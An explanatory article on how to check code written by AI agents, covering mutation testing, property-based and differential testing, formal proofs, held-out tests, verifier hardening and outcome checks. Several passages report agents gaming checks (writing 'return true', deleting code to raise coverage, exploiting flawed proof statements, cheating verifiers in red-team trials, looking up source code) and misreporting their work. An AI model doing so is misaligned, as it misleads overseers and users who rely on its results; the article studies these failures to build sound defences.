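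The tests must also use only a program's public functions. The last two conditions removed 23% of the candidates and left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. For many of the other tasks with surviving variants, STING produced no usable test, perhaps because the variants were harmless or the model couldn't find an input that exposed them.

One of the new tests caught an incomplete fix in Django. The task was to change how the `escape` function formats special characters. Another function, `urlize`, reads that text and turns web addresses into links, so it needed a matching change. An agent updated only `escape`, and the original test checked only the output of `escape`. STING's test ran text through both functions and failed because the resulting link was wrong.

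The new tests rejected 329 patches, about 8.5% of those that had passed, and lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Li and colleagues checked 66 of the rejected patches by hand and reported at most one doubtful case.

The choice of agents doesn't explain why *SWE-ABS* rejected more than STING. Seven agents appear in both studies with the same original scores. STING lowered those scores by 6.0 to 9.0 points, while *SWE-ABS* lowered them by 12.0 to 17.2.

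A more likely reason is that STING discards every test that doesn't catch one of its surviving variants, so it can find only the kinds of fault that its variants imitate. *SWE-ABS* has no such rule, and its first set of tests lowered scores by more than 10 points before it used any mutants. STING also has stricter safeguards and used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so it isn't clear how much each one matters.

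STING's rejections are probably more reliable, but it must miss many faults. *SWE-ABS* finds more but relies more on judgements about what the request implied. The earlier estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which was based on older agents, lies between the two results.

### What happens when the score becomes the target

Both measures are less useful once an agent's job is to raise them. An agent told to reach 90% coverage can write tests that call every function and check nothing, as in the test without assertions. It can also raise coverage by deleting code. With only the first call to `amount_due`, line coverage is 60%. If the agent removes the two lines that limit the voucher, the shop would owe money to anyone with a large voucher, but coverage would rise to 67% because the same call runs two of the three remaining lines.

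A mutation target is harder to satisfy with empty tests, because the tests have to fail when the program changes. But the tests can still expect wrong results. Suppose the agent misread the request and gave members 20% off instead of 10%. It runs the function for a member with a £20 voucher, gets £60 instead of the correct £70, and writes a test that expects £60. Together with the two earlier assertions, this test catches all five mutants that aren't equivalent, so the mutation score is 100% even though every member pays the wrong price.

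The agent could also improve the score by declaring surviving mutants equivalent. In the table, wrongly excluding the mutant that changes the discount would turn 4 out of 5 into 4 out of 4. If the target includes equivalent mutants, the agent may waste a long time trying to write tests that can't exist, or rewrite sound code to get rid of the mutants. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing*, a study of professional developers, found that catching every mutant was "neither practical nor desirable", partly because of the effort spent on unproductive ones.

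Surviving mutants are more useful as questions for a person. The one in the discount line shows that nobody has checked what members pay, and someone who knows the shop's rules can say in a few seconds what they should pay.

Meta's ACH system, which Harman and colleagues described in 2025, gives engineers a larger part in choosing the mutants. According to Li and colleagues' summary, engineers specify the kinds of fault that concern them, and the system combines mutation with tests written by a language model. It is meant to protect existing products against regressions, changes that break something that already works. It would also suit projects that agents edit repeatedly, since agents often break features they built earlier.

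### Requirements with no code behind them

Neither coverage nor mutation testing can find a requirement that is missing from the code. If an agent leaves out the check for expired vouchers, a coverage tool can't list that check as untested, and a mutation tool can't alter it.

*SWE-ABS* and STING partly avoid this problem because they alter the reference solution rather than the agent's patch. In the Django case, removing the call `str(passwd)` from the reference solution produces the same fault as in the 25 wrong patches, and the original tests still pass, which exposes the gap in the tests. The agents' patches never contained the call, so a tool that altered only those patches could report that the tests caught every mutant while the fault remained.

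The evidence that mutants resemble real faults has the same limit. Just and colleagues made their mutants from programs in which developers had already fixed the fault. Their 73% therefore shows how well mutants of correct code represent mistakes. It is weaker evidence about mutants of code that may be wrong, and someone who asks an agent for a new feature usually has only the agent's version to mutate.

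A language model could propose additions to the code as well as changes to what is there. For the shop, it might write a version of `amount_due` that takes the voucher's expiry date and refuses expired ones. If both versions passed the existing tests, the tests would not establish whether the shop's vouchers expire, and someone would still have to say whether they do.

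## What general properties, reference programs and proofs can check

Tests can sometimes check a general rule that holds for all inputs, or take the expected answers from another program, so a person doesn't have to supply every answer. A compression program, which makes a file smaller and can later restore the original exactly, is a good example for comparing these checks. The examples here use Zstandard (Zstd), a widely used compression format.

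### Four ways to check a compression program

*Property-based testing* checks a rule on many generated inputs. For a compression program, the usual rule is the round trip: decompressing a compressed file should return the original. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, this takes three lines:

```python
@given(binary())
def test_round_trip(data):
    assert decompress(compress(data)) == data
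```

Hypothesis runs the test on many strings of bytes. If the test fails on one, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also fails (*shrinking*), which makes the fault easier to find. The expected output is the input itself, so nobody has to work out what the compressed file should look like.

But a program that copies its input unchanged in both directions passes this test without compressing anything. Requiring every output to be smaller than its input wouldn't fix this, because no compressor can do that. There are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, so at least two files would have to share a compressed version, and the decompressor could restore only one of them. Fewer than one in 500 files of a given length can shrink by at least 10 bits. Most real files shrink because they contain repetition. A test of compression therefore needs repetitive inputs and a limit that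 somebody has chosen, for instance that a million zeros must shrink to less than a hundredth of their size.

*Metamorphic testing* changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. For example, a Zstd file is made up of frames, and a decompressor ignores any marked "skippable". Adding a skippable frame to a compressed file should therefore leave the decompressed result unchanged, and the tester can check this without knowing what the result should be. This catches the copying program, which would copy the extra frame too. It misses mistakes that affect both outputs equally, so a decompressor that always returned an empty file would pass.

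*Differential testing* compares a program with another one that the tester trusts. Two correct compressors can produce different compressed files, so the test should decompress each program's files with the other program. The compression library libdeflate comes with a test program that can compress with either libdeflate or the older library zlib and decompress with the other. This method catches some mistakes that a round trip through one program can't. If an agent misreads the format and its program both writes and reads the bits in the wrong order, the program's own decompressor undoes the mistake, but other Zstd programs will reject the files or restore the wrong data.

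The reference program can be wrong too. The release notes in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* list a case where zlib returned a different status code from the one it documents when the compressed data exactly filled the available space. A new program that followed the documentation would have failed a comparison with zlib. Another fault could make zlib write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB area of memory, but only after an invalid header and a particular sequence of calls, so comparing results on ordinary files would never have triggered it.

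*Fuzzing* runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs and looks for crashes. It relies on an implicit oracle, the rule that no input should make a program crash or access memory it shouldn't. A decompressor that returns nonsense without crashing will pass. The inputs also need some structure. An ordinary Zstd frame starts with a fixed four-byte code, which random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion tries, so random files mostly test the code that rejects them. Many fuzzers therefore start from valid files and alter them.

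The table compares how these checks would do against five faulty programs.

| Faulty program | Round trip | Extra skippable frame | Exchange with a trusted program | Fuzzing for crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input in both directions | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Writes and reads bits in the wrong order | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Always decompresses to an empty file | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
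| Crashes on damaged files | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Stores data uncompressed in valid Zstd files | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last program passes every check because the format lets a compressor store data uncompressed, which is useful for data that won't shrink. Its files are all valid and restore correctly, so only a test of their size would catch the problem.

### What a formal proof covers

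A formal proof can show that a property holds for every possible input. Someone states the property in a precise logical language, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof.

De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes an experiment with Lean, a programming language and proof checker of which he is the chief architect. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib to Lean with minimal human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved that

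decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

for every compression level and all data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte. No practical number of tests could establish this. The size limit is a by-product of the way Claude built the proof, and de Moura expects such limits to disappear as the tools improve.

De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is true for the exact property the theorem states. Here that property is again the round-trip rule, which the copying program also satisfies. The proof would be much easier for that program, because the left side of the equation simplifies to *data* immediately. Claude's version did more than copy, but the evidence for that is zlib's tests, not the theorem.

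De Moura suggests a way to prove a stronger statement. A programmer writes a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, then has an AI write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result. This amounts to differential testing on every input. The fast version is still correct only if the slow one is.

Programs also contain code that no theorem covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the theorems from the Lean version of zlib before giving it to a Claude agent, so that the agent wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and completed 105 million runs. It found no memory faults in the library's own code, which is impressive because this kind of software has a long history of them.

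It did find two other bugs. One was in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes made the library run out of memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory, but a 64-bit number that passes 2⁶⁴ − 1 starts again from zero. When a program requested 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserved only 23, and the program could write past the end of that memory.

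Relying on a proof also means assuming that the proof checker is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a tiny false proof of a theorem that took mathematicians over 350 years. The security company had found a function for cutting up text whose logical definition gave an empty string, but whose compiled code gave the whole original string for the same input. Together, these results "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The false proof needed an option that makes Lean rely on compiled code, and Lean lists this reliance if a user asks what a proof assumes. The bug was not in Lean's core checker, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days.

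### Proofs of an easier statement

A valid proof may still prove something other than what people wanted. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem, one of many that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, concerns writing large whole numbers as sums of powers of a few given numbers.

In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, then explained that Erdős had posed two versions. Harmonic's AI, Aristotle, had solved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to help with the harder one, which came from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic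 math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis from the easier version, which made it follow from a known result.

The AI didn't exploit a bad translation here. Erdős had published the easier version himself in 1997, and Harmonic's Boris Alexeev believed the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of what was on the website. A proof checker can't determine whether Erdős had meant to write the harder version. Bloom wondered if he had, but called this pure speculation.

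Problem 480 is a clearer case. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. But AI systems don't always take the easier route. In the project described in Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a mistake had weakened one of the theorems, but Claude proved the stronger version that the company's paper had claimed.

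### What agents did when told to use these techniques

In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu published an experiment on whether agents write better programs if their instructions name one of these techniques. He had OpenAI's Codex, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, implement Zstd in Rust with 26 versions of the prompt. One had no extra instructions, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as "Use property-based testing" or "Use Lean 4". One added "Make no mistakes" as a joke. He also tried four *skills*, longer instruction files that an agent can open when needed.

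Each condition had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at the higher "xhigh" setting. Luu compared how often the finished program passed every hidden test.

No technique was clearly best, and the agents without extra instructions did well above average. Agents told to "make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, which Luu attributes to chance. The lowest scores came from Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust code, followed by Alloy, a tool for checking abstract models, and differential testing. Luu warns against reading much into the order. If a condition's true success rate is 50%, chance typically moves the result of 80 runs by 5 or 6 percentage points, and with 30 conditions a few will look good by luck.

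Luu found that the agents mostly wrote ordinary unit tests and added a little of the requested technique.

| Instruction | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| QuickCheck, a property-based testing library | 63 runs checked only one property |
| Differential testing | 135 runs compared something, but none built two full implementations, and agents put the same bug in both versions |
| Fuzzing | Only 10 runs generated random inputs with a valid structure, and half of those found real bugs |
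| TLA+, a language for modelling systems | 159 runs built a model, but Luu found none that led to a change in the Rust code |
| Kani, which checks Rust code directly | One run caught a non-trivial bug and corrected it |

The agents told to use metamorphic testing checked some sensible rules, including the one about skippable frames, but their mistakes were in other parts of the program. The agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests but did worse than agents with no extra instructions.

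Agents with proof tools often proved true but irrelevant facts. One agent using Verus assumed that three numbers were each above zero and within a limit, then proved the same thing. Agents with Lean mostly proved simple arithmetic that they were unlikely to get wrong.

Even proofs about the right part of the program didn't always help. Zstd stores a certain large count in two bytes, and the correct formula for it is

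*byte1* + 256 × *byte2* + 32,512.

Many agents replaced the last plus sign with a bitwise "or", which combines the binary digits of two numbers without carrying. The result is the same when *byte2* is 0, but when *byte1* is 0 and *byte2* is 1, the "or" version gives 32,512 instead of the correct count of 32,768. Some agents used SMT solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to prove properties of this calculation, and then wrote the wrong version in Rust.

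Another common mistake was to read a stream of bits in the wrong direction. The tests often missed it because their data read the same in both directions. Luu had written one of the skills himself, in about two minutes. It told agents to identify risky areas, prefer asymmetric examples and derive the expected results separately from the code. It got the highest score, but agents often ignored parts of it. In one run, the agent identified the direction of the bits as a risk, derived the answer independently and audited its code, but then tested the code on a palindrome, which could not reveal the mistake.

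Luu also reports a misleading score. Agents given a popular testing skill scored almost as well as agents given no extra instructions, but this was partly because they never opened the skill, or opened it late, in 16 runs that all passed. When the skill did influence the agents, they scored below average.

### Naming a technique and enforcing it

Luu's experiment shows what happens when a prompt names a technique, not what the technique can do. A programmer could build differential testing into the agent's loop instead of asking for it. After each edit, a script would exchange files between the agent's program and the standard Zstd program, and the agent couldn't finish until each program could read the other's files. The agent then couldn't skip the comparison or pick easy data.

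Some of the evidence supports this view. Both conditions in which agents used proptest, a property-based testing library for Rust, scored well above average, and its automatic shrinking of failing inputs sometimes helped agents find a bug. The programmer Jamie Brandon told Luu about agents that claimed to have written snapshot tests, which compare output with a saved copy, but had written unit tests. On another project, he got reasonable tests after moving them into a separate package and giving the agents written rules about it.

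The Lean version of zlib is another reason to think the assignment matters. Claude proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for a whole compression format, when proving things about the program was part of its task. Luu's agents were asked to write a program, with a suggestion to use Lean. The models and tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. Luu did not test enforced techniques, so his experiment can't show how much they would help.

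Somebody also still has to choose which rule to enforce and which inputs to use, and the agents did this badly. In Luu's experience, agents can extend a good test setup without much supervision once a person has guided them in building it.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

A reference program removes much of the uncertainty about expected answers. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 compiled programs that they could run but not read, along with the documentation. The agents had to write programs that behaved the same way, in any programming language, within six hours and without internet access. The originals ranged from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, and included the standard Zstd program.

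Hidden tests compared the new program's output, exit codes and effects on files with those of the original. Another AI agent had written these tests by running the original on various inputs and recording the results. There were 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines of code, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests.

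Yang and colleagues also ran the tests on dummy programs that did nothing useful. Without checks on the assertions, a dummy passed 18.5% of the tests on average. An automatic tool that flagged weak assertions, such as those that checked only the exit code, reduced this to 3.7%. The researchers then removed the tests that a dummy could still pass.

At launch in May 2026, none of the nine models completely rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. A week later, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026).

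The agents could have kept comparing their programs with the reference programs until they ran out of time, but in 98.1% of runs they stopped because they decided they had finished. GPT-5.4 typically used only 17 commands per task. The agents could check almost any behaviour by running the reference program, but they had to think of what to check.

In a separate experiment, the researchers allowed internet access but still told agents not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the runs by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code.

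The benchmark treats the original program's behaviour as correct, so a bug in the original can become a requirement. The benchmark also doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a new compressor that matched the original's output but took a thousand times as long could still pass.

*ProgramBench Vetted*, a later review by the company Vetto, reports that the tests include duplicates, unfair requirements and loopholes. Duplicates distort the pass rate because an agent earns credit several times for getting one behaviour right. Vetto also built its own set of 50 similar tasks. It has five AI models write tests independently, then removes the duplicates.

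Some tests also covered behaviour that agents had little chance of discovering. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* identifies tests of two commands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that don't appear in the documentation agents received for seqtk, a program for analysing biological sequences. An agent could have learned what either command does by running it, but it would first have had to guess the name. Yang and colleagues had found no tests of undocumented commands when they audited all 200 tasks.

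## What held-out tests and outcome checks add

The agents in ProgramBench never saw the tests that graded them, so they couldn't write code to fit those tests. Hidden tests can also cover much more than visible ones. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) took agents through chains of 5 to 15 large requests on one codebase. The agents often had public tests to run, but hidden tests mostly decided whether each step passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that calculates web page layouts. It passed every public test but gave the wrong sizes to floats, which are boxes that text flows around. The public suite had two tests of floats, and the hidden suite had 22.

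The agents' own reports predicted these failures poorly. When an agent reported that a step was complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the step failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

### How feedback wears out a held-out suite

Held-out tests become less reliable as the agent learns their results. Suppose a company hides 93 tests (the average number in *SpecBench*) from its agent. It tells the agent only whether each version of the program passed at least 90% of them, and the agent revises the program after each result. The agent never sees a test, but its revisions depend on results from these particular tests. Because each result is either a pass or a fail, *k* results can lead to up to 2ᵏ different final programs, and the tests partly determine which one the agent produces. That program may therefore do better on these tests than it would on new ones.

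Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this way of counting to limit the possible error. Take a program that existed before anyone drew the tests. The chance that its pass rate on *n* random tests exceeds its true pass rate by *α* or more is at most e^(−2*nα*²). With 2ᵏ possible programs, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most 2ᵏ times as large. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *α* gives

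*α* = √((*k* ln 2 + ln 20) / (2*n*)).

With 93 tests, the pass rate can overstate the true rate by up to about 13 percentage points with no verdicts and 23 points after ten verdicts. The company would need about 310 tests to bring the limit after ten verdicts back to 13 points. If the final program passes all 93 tests, the same reasoning gives tighter limits on its failure rate of about 3% with no verdicts (the rule of three) and 10% after ten.

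The limit depends heavily on what the agent learns.

| What the agent learns about the 93 tests | Possible final programs | Overstatement at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Up to 13 points |
| Up to ten verdicts, stopping at the first pass | 11 | Up to 17 points |
| Ten verdicts, continuing after a pass | 1,024 | Up to 23 points |
| Ten exact scores | 94¹⁰ | Up to 51 points |
| Which tests failed, once | 2⁹³ | Up to 60 points |

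If an agent stops at its first pass, every earlier verdict must have been a failure, so few sequences of verdicts are possible. Naming the failed tests just once provides more information than ten overall scores do.

Like the rule of three, the formula assumes that the tests are a random sample and that their assertions catch every failure. It also assumes that nothing else about the tests reaches the agent. This assumption fails if the agent sees an error message, or if a person reads the failed tests and then rewrites the agent's instructions.

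The formula gives a worst case, and most agents probably do much less damage. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied Kaggle's machine-learning contests, where competitors submit predictions, see their score on hidden data and submit again. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers by submitting lists of random guesses, keeping those that scored above 50% and combining them by majority vote. The combined list scored well on the hidden answers but no better than chance on new ones. The false improvement from this kind of attack grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), much like the limit above.

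But in a real contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, scores on the reused data differed little from scores on data kept for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether a new version clearly beats their previous best learn very little about the hidden data. Their scoring method limits people to that check by releasing a new score only after a clear improvement. An agent that debugs one program in good faith probably resembles those competitors, while one that generates hundreds of variants and keeps the highest scorer is closer to the simulated attack.

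A company could avoid the leak by never telling the agent its results, but it would lose the benefit of feedback, which was considerable in BOBA-Bench even when the agent was told only that verification had failed. Kaggle compromises by using one part of the hidden data for the scores that competitors see and another for the final ranking. Dwork and colleagues propose a method that uses the hidden data more sparingly. It compares a result on the visible data with the same result on the hidden data, and if the two agree, it reports only that they agree. If they differ, it returns a deliberately imprecise figure. The hidden data can then be used for a very large number of checks, as long as few of them reveal a difference.

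### Changing the tests

Another defence is to keep producing new tests. Many of the tasks in *Multi-step SWE* ask an agent to implement a public standard that has an official test suite, which a model may have seen in training, so Zeng and colleagues also grade some programs on altered versions of the official tests. For Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs, they change the account balances and each transaction's computation limit, which changes the right answers, so stored answers no longer work.

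For tasks that involve speeding up code, they create the inputs at grading time and use separate inputs to check correctness and speed. They adopted some of these precautions after attacking their own early verifiers. One program that merely reused its earlier outputs appeared to run an encryption function 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the genuine reference solution.

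Altered tests are good at exposing memorised answers, but they mostly check the same behaviour as the originals. If the official suite never checks how two features interact, changing the numbers in its tests won't add that check.

### Attacking the verifier before an agent does

An agent may also find a way to pass hidden tests without doing the work. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether today's cheaper models could close such loopholes before stronger models find them.

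They first moved the tests to a separate container, a sealed-off environment that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce. One model then read the verifier's code and looked for a way to earn full marks dishonestly. When it succeeded, a second model repaired the verifier. The repair had to pass three checks:

- A reviewer confirmed that it hadn't weakened the tests or changed the task.
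- Known honest solutions still passed.
- A new agent, which had seen neither the tests nor a solution, could still complete the task.

The attacker then started again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds. On Terminal Bench, a benchmark of tasks for agents that work from the command line, GPT-5.6 Luna did this work. Stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs then tried to cheat on 102 of the tasks. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as percentages of attempts:

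| Version of the verifier | Cheating succeeded | Cheating succeeded with the verifier's code visible | Honest attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| After separation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After all repairs | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| After repairs without the three checks | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The researchers had told Opus 5 to cheat and had chosen tasks with known weaknesses, so these figures don't show how often it would cheat in ordinary work. Even after all the repairs, though, Opus 5 succeeded about five times as often when it could read the verifier's code, so keeping that code secret still helped.

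The verifiers in the last row, where nothing guarded against false rejections, were the hardest to cheat but also rejected many more honest attempts. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions but rejected a new one because it no longer copied a file that solution needed. The new agent's attempt exposed the problem, and the repairing model added the file back.

The three checks didn't prevent every loss. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Some of the lost passes may have been wrong programs that the original tests had let through, since the study counted any pass as a success.

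The repairs are cheap, at about $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, not counting some of the review. But the loop stops when its own attacker finds no new way to cheat or reaches the round limit, and a better attacker may find more. With the code visible, Opus 5 could still cheat on 72% of the repaired tasks in at least one of three attempts.

### User scenarios outside the codebase

The software company StrongDM uses a form of held-out testing in its own development. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. The team's agents soon found that a function containing only `return true` could pass narrow tests. McCarthy also worried that an agent could rewrite any test in the codebase.

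The team now writes "scenarios", each describing a complete task that a user should be able to do, and often stores them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results. The team estimates "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, rather than checking whether every test passes. This suits software that contains language models and may behave differently each time it runs.

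The scenarios depend on other companies' services, such as Slack and Google Drive. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes how the team builds working imitations of these services from their published interfaces and from unusual cases it has observed. The team compares each imitation with the live service until it finds no more differences. It can then test the agents' software on thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real service.

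The programmer Willison, who saw a demonstration, compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team. The comparison holds for secrecy, but an outside team also interprets the request differently. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that this difference shrinks when the same AI model writes and evaluates the code. It also argues that the agents are still trying to score well on a stand-in for user satisfaction. McCarthy gives no figures for how often the finished software fails, so it is hard to tell how serious these problems are in practice.

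### Outcome checks and a refund paid twice

An *outcome check* examines the state or effect that a program produces in use, rather than its answers to prepared tests. For example, one task in the hardening study was to fix a program that shuts down other programs. The original verifier relied on log entries, which an agent could write without shutting anything down. The repaired verifier checked whether the other programs had stopped.

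The table lists five kinds of outcome check, starting with the one furthest from real use.

| Check | What goes in | What the check compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final database state | A prepared database and a task | The records afterwards with those a correct program would leave | Effects outside the database and situations nobody prepared |
| Driving the running program | Clicks, typing or requests like a user's | What appears with what the user should see | Anything the user can't see |
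| Replayed traffic | Recorded requests from real use | The new program's responses with the old one's | New features and faults that both versions share |
| Staged release with rollback | Live requests from a small share of users | Errors, payments and other measures with those of the old version | Rare or slow failures and anything nobody measures |
| Users' reports | Whatever users do | What users got with what they wanted | Faults that users don't notice or don't mind |

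Suppose a coding agent builds a refund agent for an online shop, a program that reads customers' requests and pays back those that qualify. It makes each payment with this function:

```python
def refund(order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            payments.send(order.customer, order.total)
        except Timeout:
            continue
        order.status = "refunded"
        return
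```

If the payment service doesn't reply in time, the function tries again, making at most three attempts. Two unit tests replace the service with a stand-in. In one test the stand-in replies at once, and in the other it times out on the first request and replies to the second. Both tests check that the order ends up marked "refunded", and both pass.

When the stand-in times out, no money has moved, but a real payment service might pay the customer and then reply too late. The function would then send the money again, and a customer owed £40 would get £80. The usual fix is to give each refund a unique reference, so the service can recognise and ignore a repeated request.

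### Checking the final state

A check on the final state can catch the double payment before any real money moves. The tester sets up a database with one £40 order and a fake payment service that pays but doesn't send its first reply. After the refund agent finishes, the payment service's records should show one payment of £40. They show two, so the check fails.

The result of an outcome check depends on which records it covers. The shop's own database contains one order marked "refunded", as it should, so a check of that database alone would pass.

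A check that counts the wrong thing can also reject a correct agent. The verifier that Froger and colleagues built for simulated phone errands also counts how many times the agent uses each tool that changes something, but it doesn't limit lookups. Such a check would detect a second payment request. But a corrected refund agent would also send a second request after a timeout, with the same reference as the first, and the service would pay only once. The check should therefore count payments rather than requests.

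Outcome checks can also pass an agent that has done nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten benchmarks for agents and found that seven had flaws in how they judged results. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests for an airline. In 38% of the tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the database unchanged. A program that does nothing therefore scores 38%, which is higher than the score of an agent based on GPT-4o. In WebArena, where agents use websites, some questions have no answer, and the language model that judged the replies accepted an empty reply.

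The security benchmark CVE-Bench had a similar flaw. It counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. This raised the measured success rate by 32.5%.

Outcome checks can cause false rejections too. OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, relied on live websites for some of its browser tasks. When those sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks stopped working, and one leading agent's measured success rate fell 28 percentage points below its true level.

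Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every final state that a correct solution could produce, and also checking the parts of the system that should stay the same. They also say the required state should be complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to produce it. For refunds, a tester could pair each request the agent should refuse with a similar one it should pay, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so that a program that does nothing scores zero.

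### Driving the running program

Some faults appear only when somebody starts the program and uses it. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison warns that every test can pass while the server crashes on startup or an important button is missing. He has agents send requests to the running program or operate it in a real browser with tools such as Playwright. If this reveals a fault, he tells the agent to add a permanent test for it.

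The Qwen Team similarly used a browser to judge web pages that its models wrote. *The Verification Horizon* describes the team's first judge, a language model that read the code and looked at screenshots, with a checklist averaging about 26 items per task. It ranked eight models much as people did (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Such a judge may be good enough for comparing models but a poor guide to whether a particular page works. Screenshots also can't show what happens when someone opens a menu or submits a form.

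The newer judge interacts with the page. A planning model receives the task, the checklist and a description of the page's controls, and lists all the actions in one go. These include clicking a button, filling in a form and scrolling down. Playwright carries them out in a live browser and records the screen and any changes to the page. A judging model then checks the code and frames from the recording against the checklist.

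Planning every action in advance takes less compute than letting a model choose each action after seeing the last result, and it prevents one bad choice from leading to another. But the plan can't adapt. If the first click opens an unexpected window, the remaining actions may miss their targets.

The team compared the judges by using each one's scores as the training reward. With judges that relied on screenshots, alone or with code, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. With the browser-based judge, code length stayed stable and the model scored higher on test tasks.

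In another experiment, the team used the browser-based judge to help pick the best of four attempts at each task, then trained a model on the selected attempts. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its score on an automated benchmark from 1509 to 1545. The published comparison is with the model before this training, so some of the gain might have occurred with a different judge. Still, people preferred the trained model's output, which is better evidence of improvement than a higher score from the judge itself.

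Testing the refund agent through the shop's website would probably not reveal the double payment, because the page would show "£40 refunded" whether the customer had received £40 or £80. The tester would also need to check the customer's bank statement.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Prepared tasks include only the situations somebody thought of. Recorded traffic also includes odd things users did, and the old program's responses serve as the expected answers.

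*Multi-step SWE* uses this method for tasks that move an existing application to newer versions of the software it depends on. Hidden recordings show how the original application behaved, and Zeng and colleagues adjust them only for changes that the instructions mention. In one task, a GPT-6 Astra agent upgraded a component called Guice without being asked. The upgrade changed how the application handled two web requests, so the step failed. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

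The comparison works best when behaviour is supposed to stay the same. If the shop has never offered automatic refunds, it has no old responses to compare with the new ones. If the old program also paid twice after a timeout, paying twice would pass the replay.

A replay must also avoid repeating the original effects. Sending last month's refund requests to the real payment service would pay those customers again, so the shop needs an imitation of the service. The imitation would have to reproduce late replies as well as prompt ones. StrongDM builds unusual cases like this into its imitations, but only after somebody has observed them or found them in the service's documentation.

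### Releasing to a few users and listening to everyone

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's, and returns to the old version if something goes wrong. The real payment service will eventually send a late reply, so nobody has to imagine one or record it in advance.

The company could still miss the fault if it checked only the average cost of a refund. If the payment service replies too late once in every 1,000 refunds, the average refund costs the shop only 0.1% more than it should, which would be too small to notice amid ordinary daily variation. Matching each payment to its refund would show the fault the first time it happened.

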